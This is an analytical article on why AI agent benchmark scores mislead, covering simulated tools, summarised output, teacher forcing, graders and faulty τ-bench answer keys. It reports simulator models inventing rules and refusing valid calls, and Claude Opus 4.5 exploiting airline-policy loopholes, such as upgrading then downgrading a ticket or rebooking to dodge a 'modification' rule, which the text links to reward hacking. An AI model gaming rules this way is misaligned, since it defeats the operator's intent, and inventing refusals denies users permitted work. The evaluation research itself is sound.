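The more calls a task needs, the more likely it is that at least one valid call will be wrongly refused. The generated code accepted 23 of the 25 valid calls, or 92%. If each valid call had an independent 8% chance of being refused, a run of five would avoid a wrong refusal about 66% of the time (0.92^5). With the documentation-only simulator, which accepted 48%, the figure would be under 3%. These estimates are rough, because the errors probably cluster in particular tools and an agent can try again. Fifty calls to one application are also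 a small sample for a benchmark that simulates 12 personal applications.

### Keeping track of what changed

A tool call that changes data must return the right reply and update the stored data correctly. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can simulate both. It used 400 tool calls from 167 artificial environments written in Python, such as a system that checks one-time passwords. For each call, the model received the complete stored data, the arguments and the tool's source code. It had to predict the reply and list every change to the data. The correct answers came from running the code.

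This task is easier than most tool simulation. The model doesn't have to infer the rules from documentation or reconstruct the data from earlier messages, and an error in one call doesn't carry over to the next.

The seven models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They left the data correct in 99% to 100% of cases when a call changed nothing, but got all the changes right in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. Letting the models reason first raised the second figure to 19% to 25%. They succeeded in 36% to 72% of cases with a single change to make, and in at most 4% with five. But all six models whose answers Liu and colleagues examined correctly handled a call that blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar, because it made the same change ten times.

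The agent often has no way to notice these failures. For four of the seven models, at least half of the failures that involved three or more changes came with a reply that exactly matched the real tool's. The reply is correct but the data behind it is wrong, much as when MedAgentBench confirms an order that it never stores. The simulated tool's fault is harder to find, however, because it appears on some calls and not others.

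The scoring is strict, and some of these failures would do no harm in a benchmark. In one example, a password check should update five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5 listed all five but gave a time 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as wrong. No model could have known the exact time without running the code. Such values appear in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes.

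Even if every failure that involved such a value counted as a success, GPT-5.4 would be right on only about 42% of the 250 calls with three or more changes. It was actually right on 48 of them, or 19%. On the password check itself, it predicted no changes.

Some errors resembled the wrong refusals in *MCP-Persona*. One call submitted three valid wildlife sightings, made more than eleven days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid. The source code contained neither problem. These models seem to have added rules that such a system might have, even though they were given the actual rules.

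These results measure how faithfully simulators reproduce a Python program, but anyone who has the program can run it instead. The results are more useful as a warning about simulators with no such program behind them. They matter most for graders that check the whole database, as τ-bench's does. If a language model maintained that database, one omitted field could fail a run in which the agent made no mistake, whereas a judge that reads only the agent's final answer wouldn't detect the omission.

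### Success rates with real and simulated tools

None of these tests measures how much simulated tools change an agent's score. Measuring that requires the same agents to attempt the same tasks with real and simulated tools, as in Guo and colleagues' MirrorAPI study. The team wrote new tasks for APIs that were still running and ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on them with the real tools. They discarded any task in which a tool didn't work, which left 158. Three models then attempted these tasks with the real tools, with tools simulated by GPT-4o and with tools simulated by MirrorAPI. Each model tried both working straight through the task and using a search method that can back up and try another route.

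Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real tools for all six combinations, but scores with GPT-4o as the simulator were significantly lower. A poor simulator can therefore make agents look worse than they are.

Guo and colleagues don't explain the direction of the gap, but the wrong refusals in the other two studies suggest a reason. An agent that makes a valid call and receives an invented error will waste steps or give up. Wrong acceptances would raise scores, but a competent agent makes more valid calls than invalid ones, so wrong refusals can lower its score more than wrong acceptances can raise it. The size of the gap may differ for a simulator built on a newer model than GPT-4o.

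The choice of tasks also affects whether simulated or real tools give higher scores. The team kept only tasks whose real tools worked, so the real environment was at its best. On ToolBench's original tasks, more than half of the API calls fail, while a simulator always answers, so simulated tools would probably have given higher scores. The team discarded those tasks for this reason.

In the 2024 study, a less direct comparison gave a different result. Guo and colleagues again took up to half of the working tools offline, but this time sent the calls to the GPT-4 Turbo simulator instead of returning an error. The agents' scores hardly changed. This simulator had real calls as examples and replaced only some of the tools, which may be why it affected scores less than GPT-4o did later. GPT-4 Turbo also graded the answers. It could check whether an answer looked complete, but a made-up temperature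 would pass that check as easily as a real one, so the similar scores are weak evidence that the simulated replies were faithful.

Changing the simulator can shift scores too. When the team simulated tools with two versions of GPT-4 Turbo at two randomness settings, each agent's score varied by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points. They consider this normal variation, which is plausible because they ran each combination only once. Still, two models a couple of points apart on such a benchmark could easily swap ranks.

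A simulator may affect some agents' scores more than others', which can change their rankings. On StableToolBench in 2024, the search method that can back up raised the score of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, from 33.9% to 46.6%. In 2025, with a version of MirrorAPI supplying the replies, the same model scored 22.8% without the method and 22.9% with it. Guo and colleagues think the advantage shrank because fewer tools failed, so agents had less use for a second attempt. The grader had also changed, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, which could account for part of the difference. If their explanation is right, tools that rarely fail hide the value of recovering from failure, and an agent built for unreliable services will rank lower on the benchmark than it would in use.

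## What changes when tool output is summarised, cut short or replaced?

Even when a tool returns exactly what the real service would, the agent may not receive all of it. Many harnesses shorten long tool output before passing it to the model. Some also delete older parts of the run from the prompt, or replace the model's earlier steps with correct ones. The grader may also work from a shortened record. Any of these changes can alter the success rate even if the tools, tasks and model stay the same.

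### A search that returns 14 orders

Suppose a customer wants to cancel the one order that hasn't shipped, but doesn't remember its number. The agent calls a search tool, which returns 14 orders, each with a number, a date, a list of items and a status. The agent has to find the only order marked pending, W5107, and pass its number to the cancellation tool.

If the harness replaces the search result with a summary such as "14 orders found, only W5107 is pending", the right order is already singled out, and a model that would have picked the wrong one will pass. If the summary is only "14 orders found", it omits the identifier needed for the next call, and even a perfect model will fail unless another tool supplies it.

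Cutting the list off after five orders could make the task easier or harder. If W5107 is among the five, the agent has fewer wrong orders to choose from. If it isn't, the agent can succeed only by noticing the cut and asking for the rest.

A rough model shows what this does to scores. Suppose summaries give away the answer in a share *a* of the tasks and remove something essential in a share *b*, and that these tasks are otherwise typical. A model that succeeds on a share *p* of tasks with full output will then score

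p′ = a + (1 − a − b) × p

If *a* and *b* are both 10%, a model with a true success rate of 80% scores 74%, and one with a true rate of 30% scores 34%. The stronger model's score falls because it has more successes to lose. The gap between the models shrinks from 50 points to 40, but their ranking stays the same because the summaries affect both in the same way. The ranking can also change if some models handle missing information better than others.

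### The same agent with full, masked and summarised output

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison. It tested one agent, SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. In preliminary runs, tool output made up about 84% of an average turn, so shortening it saves a lot of money.

The experiment compared three versions of the harness. The first kept every turn in full. The second masked old observations: it replaced any tool output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder but kept the agent's reasoning and actions. The third used a language model to condense older turns into a running summary, 21 turns at a time, and left the latest ten intact.

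| Model | Full output | Old output masked | Old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that masking and summarising tool output both more than halve the cost without significantly lowering success rates. This holds for most of their table, but they mark both drops in the last row as statistically significant. With full output, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 7.6 points higher with reasoning than without it. That lead almost vanished with masking, and with summaries the version without reasoning scored 4.6 points higher. The 4.6-point difference is within the margin of error, but whether reasoning appears to help still depends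 on which of the three harnesses is used.

With summaries, Qwen3-Coder's runs were also 15% longer on average than with full output. The researchers suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop.

The right amount of masking also depended on the harness. OpenHands, another software agent, performed much worse under the ten-turn rule on a sample of 50 problems, but recovered when the window was widened to 58 turns. The paper suggests this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts with syntax errors in the history, which fill up a short window, while SWE-agent removes them.

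Both methods leave the latest ten observations unchanged, so the experiment doesn't cover cases like the search for W5107, where a summary replaces output that the next call depends on. A programming agent can also reopen a file whose contents are no longer in its prompt. The authors warn that their findings may not carry over to fields where tool output is shorter. The summaries test changes to tool output less directly than masking does, because they also condense the agent's reasoning.

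### Benchmarks that compress every observation

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Bench*, shorten the newest output as well. Their benchmark connects agents to 28 live servers with 250 tools and sets 104 tasks. After each round of calls, the harness summarises what the tools returned, and the agent uses these summaries to plan its next step and write its final answer. The team calls this step crucial because some tools return very long outputs that would otherwise fill the model's prompt.

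Some of the tasks depend on details that a summary could easily drop. In one, a user researching drug resistance in melanoma asks for the five most influential papers of the past year, the trials now recruiting patients and the ten most recent reports of serious side effects, and insists on real paper IDs and trial numbers. If the summary mentions several recruiting trials but omits their numbers, the agent can't provide them without another search, even if it chose its tools well. A summary could also make the task easier by picking out the five papers, which is part of what the agent was asked to do.

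Wang, Chang and colleagues tested whether shuffling the order of the judge's criteria and averaging the resulting scores makes its verdicts more consistent, but that experiment doesn't vary the compression. Four models on their leaderboard score between 0.678 and 0.692 overall, so if compression shifted scores by even one or two hundredths, it could reorder them.

*ACON* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test of compression in a tool-calling benchmark. It compares agents with no compression, compressed history and compressed observations on AppWorld, where they use simulated everyday apps through their interfaces. Because it aims to improve the compressor's instructions, it is a better guide to how much performance agents lose under careful compression than to how a benchmark's existing summaries affect its scores. No published study seems to have taken a tool-calling benchmark that normally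 compresses its observations and rerun it with the full output, which would show how far its scores are off.

### When the harness deletes part of the history

A harness can pass each new observation to the agent in full and still remove it later. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in a commercial video game, keeps at most ten pairs of screenshots and replies in the main version of its online tasks. When a run exceeds that limit, the harness drops the oldest five pairs but keeps the instruction. The agent then loses any information it read in the dropped screenshots, unless it repeated that information in a reply that remains.

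A model's own earlier reasoning can matter as much as the tool output. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before each call, and it normally stays in the context for later turns. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, removed this reasoning from all earlier turns but kept every call and tool reply. They ran eight models on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, three times in each condition, and graded the runs with the benchmark's official checker.

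| Model | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The table shows five of the eight models; the scores of the other three changed by about three points or less. The first two models in the table attempted 200 tasks and the others 794, so it is safer to compare figures within a row than between rows.

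Without its earlier reasoning, Baichuan-M2-32B failed almost every task, although its prompt still contained all the facts it had collected. In one task, it had reached the correct state in four calls. When the reasoning was removed, it changed to a folder and stopped. Qwen3-8B repeated work. On one task it went from 6 calls to 410 and still passed, so its success rate doesn't reflect the extra calls. Model size didn't predict the effect. Of the three models with 32 billion parameters, one lost 51.3 points, one lost 1.3 and one gained 0.2.

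This shows that a harness setting that hardly affects one model can ruin another's performance, but it isn't evidence about summarised tool output, because the tool output never changed. People who run a benchmark may not know which setting they have. According to Li and colleagues, AI companies differ in how they handle old reasoning, and services that route requests between companies commonly strip it out. The same model could therefore get very different scores depending on how the request reached it.

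### Is a summary unfair if the real agent gets it too?

Developers of agents can reasonably reply that commercial and open-source agents also shorten their histories, to save money and stay within the model's limits. If a shop's deployed agent will receive "14 orders found", then a benchmark that gives it the same summary correctly predicts that it won't cancel W5107. The score describes the model and harness together, as the shop will use them.

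*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven agent benchmarks to one shared harness, kept each benchmark's criteria for success, and compared the results with the published ones. Some scores rose and others fell. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on a set of database tasks, apparently because the new format for tool calls caused fewer parsing errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 35.5 points on the shop tasks of τ²-bench. On the shop tasks of the original τ-bench, GPT-4o had led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the shared harness GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.7%.

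Most of these models are old. Because the shared harness changed the prompts, the format of tool calls and the control logic all at once, none of the change in scores can be attributed to shortened output. The reversal is still a reason not to treat a score as a property of the model alone.

The reply therefore works only if the reader uses the same harness with the same rules for shortening, which is often not true of people reading a published score. A company that builds its own agent around the winning model may find that its summaries keep different information. The OpenHands result shows that even the same ten-turn rule can work in one harness and fail in another. Such a company would learn more from a test with full output, or with several kinds of summary, than from a score that depends on someone else's way of shortening it.

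### Tests that supply the correct earlier steps

Some benchmarks use teacher forcing, which replaces the agent's own history with the reference trajectory. They show the model the opening steps, ask only for the next call, and then continue from the correct call regardless of what the model wrote. The agent's mistakes therefore never carry over into later steps, whereas in deployment they can.

In the example with 14 orders, an agent might wrongly choose W5093, which has already shipped. A teacher-forced test marks that step as wrong, replaces it in the history with the correct order, W5107, and has the agent continue from there. The agent may then get credit for correctly telling the customer about the cancellation, even though in a real run it would have tried to cancel the wrong order.

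Agents with the same accuracy per step can therefore complete very different numbers of tasks. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of five steps each and gets 45 of the 50 steps right, for a step accuracy of 90%. If any error ruins a task, the agent completes five tasks when its errors fall in five different tasks, and nine when they all fall in one. An agent also gets no credit for noticing and repairing its own errors, because the test repairs them first.

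*GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested models in two modes on the same 229 human-written tasks, which involve images and 14 working tools. In step-by-step mode, the model received the first *n* steps of the reference trajectory and had to predict step *n* + 1 without running any tool. In end-to-end mode, the model called the tools itself, and each step built on the last.

The two strongest models swapped places between the two modes. GPT-4o chose the right tool in 70.4% of steps, against 61.4% for GPT-4, but reached the right final answer less often (41.5% against 46.6%). *GTA* attributes this to arguments, the details passed to a tool, where GPT-4o scored 35.2% and GPT-4 37.9%. That gap is small, so it may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 also had the highest share of tool calls that ran without an error in the end-to-end runs. Both models are long outdated, but it is still true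 that a model's rank can differ between the two modes. The successor, *GTA-2*, keeps these short tasks and adds long, open-ended ones.

*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that picks a few promising tools from a large collection at each step, so the model doesn't have to read through all of them. In the teacher-forced test, the system showed GPT-5.4 only 5 of 128 tools drawn from retail and telecom tasks. The model chose the correct tool 61.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% when it saw the whole collection. When the agent had to continue from its own calls, it completed about the same share of tasks with the system (58.3%) as without it (58.2%).

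The agent's own mistakes may not account for exactly 4.6 points of lost advantage, because one figure counts correct tool choices and the other counts completed tasks. The free runs also showed the model a larger share of the tools, 23%. Kher and colleagues make teacher forcing their main test because they want to measure the selection system without interference from earlier errors, and it is a sensible choice for that purpose. However, it would be misleading to read 61.9% as the share of tasks the agent would finish.

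Two studies of other tasks suggest how much the supplied history might matter. In *CTE-Bench* (2026), models predicted a long series of replies from a piece of software, building on their own earlier predictions. The first error typically came at the second or third call, and no model predicted the first ten replies correctly in more than 9.8% of scenarios. This task is closer to the simulated tools discussed earlier than to an agent's work, but it shows how soon a model can start relying on false information.

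*OmniAssistBench* (2026), which tests assistants on video and audio, replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones. This could raise scores, but often not by much. The models also quickly copied the shorter style of the reference answers. So a supplied history removes errors but also gives the model an example to imitate, which may help or hurt depending on the grading criteria.

*PAIR* (2026) uses a milder form of replacement to compare training methods on GTA and ToolBench. The agent chooses its own calls, but the replies come from a store built from the reference dialogue. The store has the same strengths and gaps as StableToolBench's recordings, and the gaps affect any agent that takes a valid route that differs from the reference.

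### What the grader doesn't see

Withholding evidence from the grader can change its verdict on the same agent run. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, using 150 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop programs, all recorded as failures by five benchmarks. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, reviewed each run separately and decided whether the agent had really failed, the grader had rejected a good result, or the task was broken.

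The judges normally received the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5's verdict changed on 12 runs and Claude's on 13, or 8% to 9% of the runs.

| | With screenshots | Without screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| False fails that GPT-5.5 detected | 14 | 8 |
| False fails that Claude detected | 10 | 6 |
| Agreement between the judges (κ) | 0.71 | 0.60 |

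The last row uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Both judges became more willing to accept the recorded failure, which makes sense if the only proof of success in the record was on the screen.

Screenshots can also expose a real failure. In one run on a business-software benchmark, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times, and the screenshots show the same empty page each time. A reader who saw only a list of clicks could think the agent was working through pages of results.

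A changed verdict isn't necessarily wrong, and some of the 12 and 13 changes could be ordinary variation, since a judge may occasionally give different verdicts on identical evidence. The drop in detected false fails is more informative because it occurred with both judges, and because the human reviewers and judges together eventually settled on 16 false fails in the sample. All the runs were recorded failures, so the experiment can't show how often missing evidence lets a bad run pass.

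For tool-calling agents, the missing evidence is more likely to be a tool's reply than a screenshot. The judge in MCP-Bench uses a summarised record of the run to assess, among other things, whether the agent used the right arguments and supported its claims. If the summary omits a trial number, the judge can't tell whether the agent copied it from a tool or made it up. A judge that doesn't see the tool replies may also miss that an agent answered before any tool had run.

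The deployed agent's use of summaries doesn't justify giving the grader only summaries, because the grader isn't part of the product. A short summary may even be a reason to give the grader more. If the agent saw only "14 orders found" and cancelled the wrong order, W5093, a grader with the same summary can detect the cancellation but not the mistake. It needs the full list to identify the mistake and the agent's summary to trace the cause.

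## How often is the reference answer wrong or too narrow?

A grader with the complete record of a run can still give the wrong verdict, because it compares that record with a reference answer somebody wrote in advance. The writer may have made a mistake or overlooked another good way to do the task.

Some audits count faulty answer keys, while others count runs that got a wrong verdict. These numbers can differ a lot because a faulty key often doesn't change the verdict. If the reference trajectory for cancelling a booking included a pointless flight search, τ-bench would still pass an agent that skipped it, since searching doesn't change the database.

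### How BFCL checks a call

For tasks that need a single call, Patil and colleagues check the structure of the call instead of running it, which lets their leaderboard cover thousands of functions. The checker parses the model's text into an abstract syntax tree, then compares the function's name and the names and values of its arguments with the answer key. The function name must match, every required argument must be present, and the model must not add arguments that the function doesn't have. Each value must also have the right type and appear on a list of allowed values for that argument.

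Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York, and the answer key allows "New York", "New York, NY" and "NYC" for the argument `city`. The checker ignores capital letters, spaces and most punctuation, so "new york" passes. But "New York City" fails because whoever wrote the key didn't think to include it, although a real weather service would almost certainly accept it.

Lists like this work well for numbers and for arguments with a few fixed options, but less well for place names, search terms and dates. For example, unless the tool's description fixes a date format, the key has to list both "15 May 2024" and "2024-05-15".

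In multi-turn conversations, BFCL runs the calls in small simulated applications, such as a file system. After each turn, the checker compares the data in these applications with the data that the reference calls produce. An agent may therefore arrive at the same data in a different way, but even a trivial difference in the data counts as a failure.

### Three experts read 496 runs

In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published the broadest check of official verdicts on tool-use benchmarks. They ran MiniMax M2.7 on BFCL v4 and two benchmarks that use LLM judges, and Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each run and then resolved their disagreements.

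The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of the 496 runs, or 18.5%. BFCL accounted for 40 disagreements in 200 runs (20%) and τ²-bench for 11 in 112 (9.8%). The other 41 came from the benchmarks with LLM judges.

On τ²-bench, eight of the 11 errors were false fails and three were false passes. Kimi K2.6 should therefore have had five more passes, which means its reported success rate was about 4.5 points too low. The paper doesn't divide BFCL's 40 errors into false passes and false fails, so the same calculation isn't possible there. If all 40 were false fails, the score would be 20 points too low, and if they were evenly split, it would be correct. The faults that Vaghasiya and colleagues describe in BFCL's checker mostly reject good runs, so the score was probably too low, by an unknown amount.

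The audit covered only one agent on each benchmark. An agent encounters only some of a benchmark's faults, so another agent might have produced a different error rate on the same tasks. The figures for BFCL and τ²-bench also come from different models, so it's risky to conclude that BFCL's keys are twice as bad. With only one agent per benchmark, the audit can't show whether the errors change any rankings.

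The paper doesn't explain how the 200 BFCL tasks were chosen, or how often the experts disagreed before settling on a verdict. Even if the 200 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points either way. Vaghasiya and colleagues also have an interest in the result, because the same paper introduces their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. The individual errors are still real, and a reader can check the best-documented one by adding two numbers.

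### The customer whose flights cost $708

In τ²-bench's Task 7, a customer wants to cancel two bookings, XEHM4B and 59XX6W, and asks for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two other bookings cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. It also makes all five expected tool calls and leaves the database in the expected state. The run still fails because the grader searches the agent's final reply for "1628" and doesn't find it.

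According to Vaghasiya and colleagues, the $1,628 includes an extra $920 for bookings that the customer asked to cancel. The customer was clearly asking only about the *other* flights.

Vaghasiya and colleagues partly blame the search for an exact string. That method has weaknesses, but an LLM judge with $1,628 as its reference would also have rejected $708.

The paper lists this task under τ²-bench's shop tasks, though it is about flights. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes booking XEHM4B in its corrections to the airline tasks, which confirms that the task belongs there. The airline section has only 50 tasks, so the 112 audited runs can't all come from it. Either the sample mixed the two sections, or the example came from outside the sample. The 9.8% is therefore not a safe estimate for the shop tasks alone.

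Cuadron and colleagues had found a different fault in the reference answer for XEHM4B. It upgraded the booking to economy before cancelling it, but they read the policy as requiring business class. If the release that Vaghasiya and colleagues used still had the economy upgrade, an agent whose calls all matched the reference answer had broken the policy, and the experts may have been wrong to pass it.

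### Wrong answers, missing alternatives and irrelevant details

The key for Task 7 is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found others like it when they reviewed every task in the original τ-bench. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version available. The reference answer exchanges item 8069050545 for itself, although the policy says an exchange must involve a different option. In an airline task, the reference answer gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer doesn't want to do, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task.

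Other keys contain a correct answer but leave out equally good ones. An agent that cancels a shop order has to record a reason. In two of the tasks, "no longer needed" and "ordered by mistake" are both acceptable, but the original keys allowed only one. Since the reason goes into the database, an agent that picked the other one failed. In an airline task, the customer asks for the second-cheapest flight and two options qualify, but the key accepted only one.

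A key like this can make a reliable agent look inconsistent, as random grading errors do, though it doesn't reward bad behaviour. An agent that always cancels the order properly but picks each of the two reasons half the time will pass only half its attempts, because the key accepts only one reason.

When a reference answer is wrong or too narrow, the cause is often a vague instruction. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail. In one case, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. The designers can repair such a task by naming the card or accepting both.

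The third problem is that the grader can compare details that have nothing to do with the task, even when the reference answer is correct and the only one possible. Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, of which the official checker had passed 25 and failed 25. Five of the failures were empty replies. The other 20 all had the error label for a mismatch between the simulated application's data and the reference.

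Some of those 20 agents had left out a required action and were correctly failed. In other cases, the data differed only in punctuation or in fields that didn't matter to the user, or the checker ended the run before the agent could correct an earlier mistake. For example, an agent asked to tell a colleague "Running late" has done the job even if it adds a full stop. The paper doesn't break the 20 down further, so readers can't tell from BFCL's error labels how many of these failures were real.

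Deciding which details matter takes judgement. A traveller would care about getting three free bags instead of none, even if both are acceptable, but not about the full stop.

### When Claude upgraded the ticket first

In one of τ²-bench's airline tasks, a customer wants to move a basic economy flight by two days. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the expected outcome is a refusal. Anthropic's November 2025 launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes another solution. The policy lets any passenger change cabin class, and lets passengers in the higher classes change flights. Claude proposed upgrading the ticket to economy or business and then moving the flight, which the grader counted as a failure.

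The best argument for calling it a success is the policy's wording. The agent's instructions state that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". Each of the two steps is allowed, and the customer pays for the upgrade, so the airline gets the price of a more flexible ticket. In a different airline task, the answer key as corrected by Cuadron and colleagues also has the agent upgrade a basic economy booking and then switch it to a nonstop flight, and they describe upgrading first as the policy's rule. It is hard to fault an agent for using a method that another task's key prescribes.

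But the airline presumably sells basic economy cheaply because customers can't change it. Anthropic is more reserved in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanied the launch, which describes the upgrade as a way to reach an outcome the policy was meant to prevent, and as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. The system card also reports less sympathetic variants. Claude sometimes cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification", and it could move the customer back to a cheaper cabin after changing the flight. A company that deployed this agent might be unhappy to find that its policy allowed this.

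Zvi's commentary on the system card, *Claude Opus 4.5*, points out that the card doesn't give Anthropic's opinion of the behaviour. Anthropic's announcement calls the solution legitimate, but it was also written to promote the model. The announcement adds that in other contexts, finding a way around an intended limit could count as reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a test or an instruction to get credit without doing what its designers wanted.

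Anthropic also tried a policy that explicitly ruled out every route to a changed flight, and Claude then stopped using the loopholes. That suggests the model was following the rules as it read them. If the task tests whether an agent obeys a written policy, it seems wrong to fail an agent for upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight. An agent that afterwards moves the customer back to basic economy is harder to defend, because the upgrade then serves only to get around the rule.

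Because of such loopholes, Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

### What happened to scores after the corrections

Anthropic wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks that deals with the loopholes and several other faults in the tasks and grading. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon corrected both the airline and shop sections of the original benchmark and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. They changed 24 of the 50 airline answer keys and 18 of the 115 shop answer keys, and clarified the vague instructions.

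| Model | Corrections by | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.1% | 87.8% | +17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 70.0% | 77.4% | +7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 63.0% | 77.9% | +14.9 |
| GPT-5 | Cuadron and colleagues | 45.3% | 78.9% | +33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cuadron and colleagues | 51.3% | 72.1% | +20.8 |
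| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Cuadron and colleagues | 49.3% | 58.5% | +9.2 |

All of these models have successors, but the table shows how much a faulty answer key can distort a comparison. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 appeared equally good. On the corrected ones, Opus 4.5 was ten points ahead, and the older Opus 4.1 had caught up with Sonnet 4.5.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults capped airline scores at roughly 70%, about what the two newer Claude models had scored. When strong models reach a ceiling like this, their scores no longer show the differences between them. An agent can still exceed the ceiling if its mistakes match those in the answer key.

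GPT-5 rose from last place to first among the three models that Cuadron and colleagues tested. Its last place is uncertain because only six points separated the models on the original tasks, which each model attempted three times. But its 33.6-point gain is too large to be chance. The paper doesn't explain why GPT-5 gained so much more than Qwen3. GPT-5 may have followed the policy more strictly, and so failed more often when the answer key violated it.

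The shop scores changed much less, by 2.6 to 9.0 points. Cuadron and colleagues put the original ceiling there at about 92%.

These ceilings also help show how many of the corrected keys had been blocking good agents. A cap of 70% means about 15 of the 50 airline tasks were out of reach, fewer than the 24 corrected keys. For the shop, a cap of 92% means about nine tasks were out of reach, half the number of corrected keys (18). Several of the shop corrections could hardly have affected a verdict. One removes an unnecessary calculation from the reference trajectory, and another lets the agent cancel two orders in either sequence. τ-bench compares only the final database, so it would have passed those runs before the corrections.

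The increases in the table don't measure false fails alone, because both sets of corrections changed the tasks as well as the grading. For example, if the simulated customer now says which credit card she wants to use, the agent has an easier job. Separating the two effects would require grading the same runs with the old and the new keys.

Faulty keys can also distort experiments that use the benchmark to test an improvement. *SABER* is mainly about a method of the same name, which reminds an agent of the rules and then makes it confirm each change with the customer. The method raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. In the paper's results, the gains are larger on the corrected benchmark for only some of the models, although Cuadron and colleagues write that they are consistently larger. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 5.0 points on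 the original shop tasks but lost 1.3 on the corrected ones.

### Removing tasks, or revising them again

Princeton HAL removed the faulty airline tasks from its cleaned leaderboard instead of correcting them. It lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems, the same number that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, and links to their paper. The problems it names are answer keys that contradict the policy, wrong passenger details, values of the wrong data type, and requests that are impossible because they refer to dates that have already passed.

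Accuracies on the full set reach 58.8%, while Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists accuracies as high as 83.1% on the 26 tasks left after 24 were removed. Removing a task is safer than rewriting it because nobody has to decide on a new correct answer. But the remaining tasks may be easier than the removed ones, so better keys may not explain the whole increase. With only 26 tasks, each one also counts for nearly four percentage points.

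In March 2026, Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, included corrections in a new release, τ³-bench. Barres and colleagues count more than 75 task fixes. They removed wrong expected actions, clarified instructions, repaired constraints that no agent could satisfy, and specified what the customer should do if the first request fails. They credit much of this work to Amazon's audit and several proposals from Anthropic. They don't give scores for the same models before and after the fixes. Later in 2026, Sierra reported that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the airline, shop and telecom tasks. That is well above the old airline ceiling, but the models had also improved in the meantime.

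An airline score is now hard to interpret unless the edition is named. The audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues came out four months after τ³-bench but refers only to τ²-bench, without naming a release, so the $1,628 could be a fault that the maintainers missed or one they had already fixed.

The same kind of repair has raised scores on other agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line tasks, changed 28 tasks in version 2.1. In one, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests expected a different dialect, Spark SQL. Several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable after the changes.

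A corrected key can also be wrong, because it still depends on somebody's judgement. In one airline task, the customer says that somebody has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the original reference answer, the agent looks up the booking and doesn't change it. Cuadron and colleagues changed the answer so that the agent cancels. Their explanation mentions the customer's claim but none of the policy's grounds for cancelling, such as insurance or the 24-hour rule. If the booking doesn't meet any of them, an agent that refuses is right and would have passed with the original key.

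## How can a run that did not do the task pass an automatic check?

A failed run can pass even when the reference answer is correct. A grader written as ordinary code checks for a few signs of success, such as the right data in a database or the right string in a reply, and an agent can sometimes produce these without doing the task.

### Passing by doing nothing

When the agent should refuse a request, τ-bench also passes an empty reply, because the database stays unchanged either way. Zhu and colleagues tested this with an agent that ends every conversation immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6.0% of the shop tasks (7 of 115). In the tasks it passed, the correct final database is the same as the original and the answer key has no required string.

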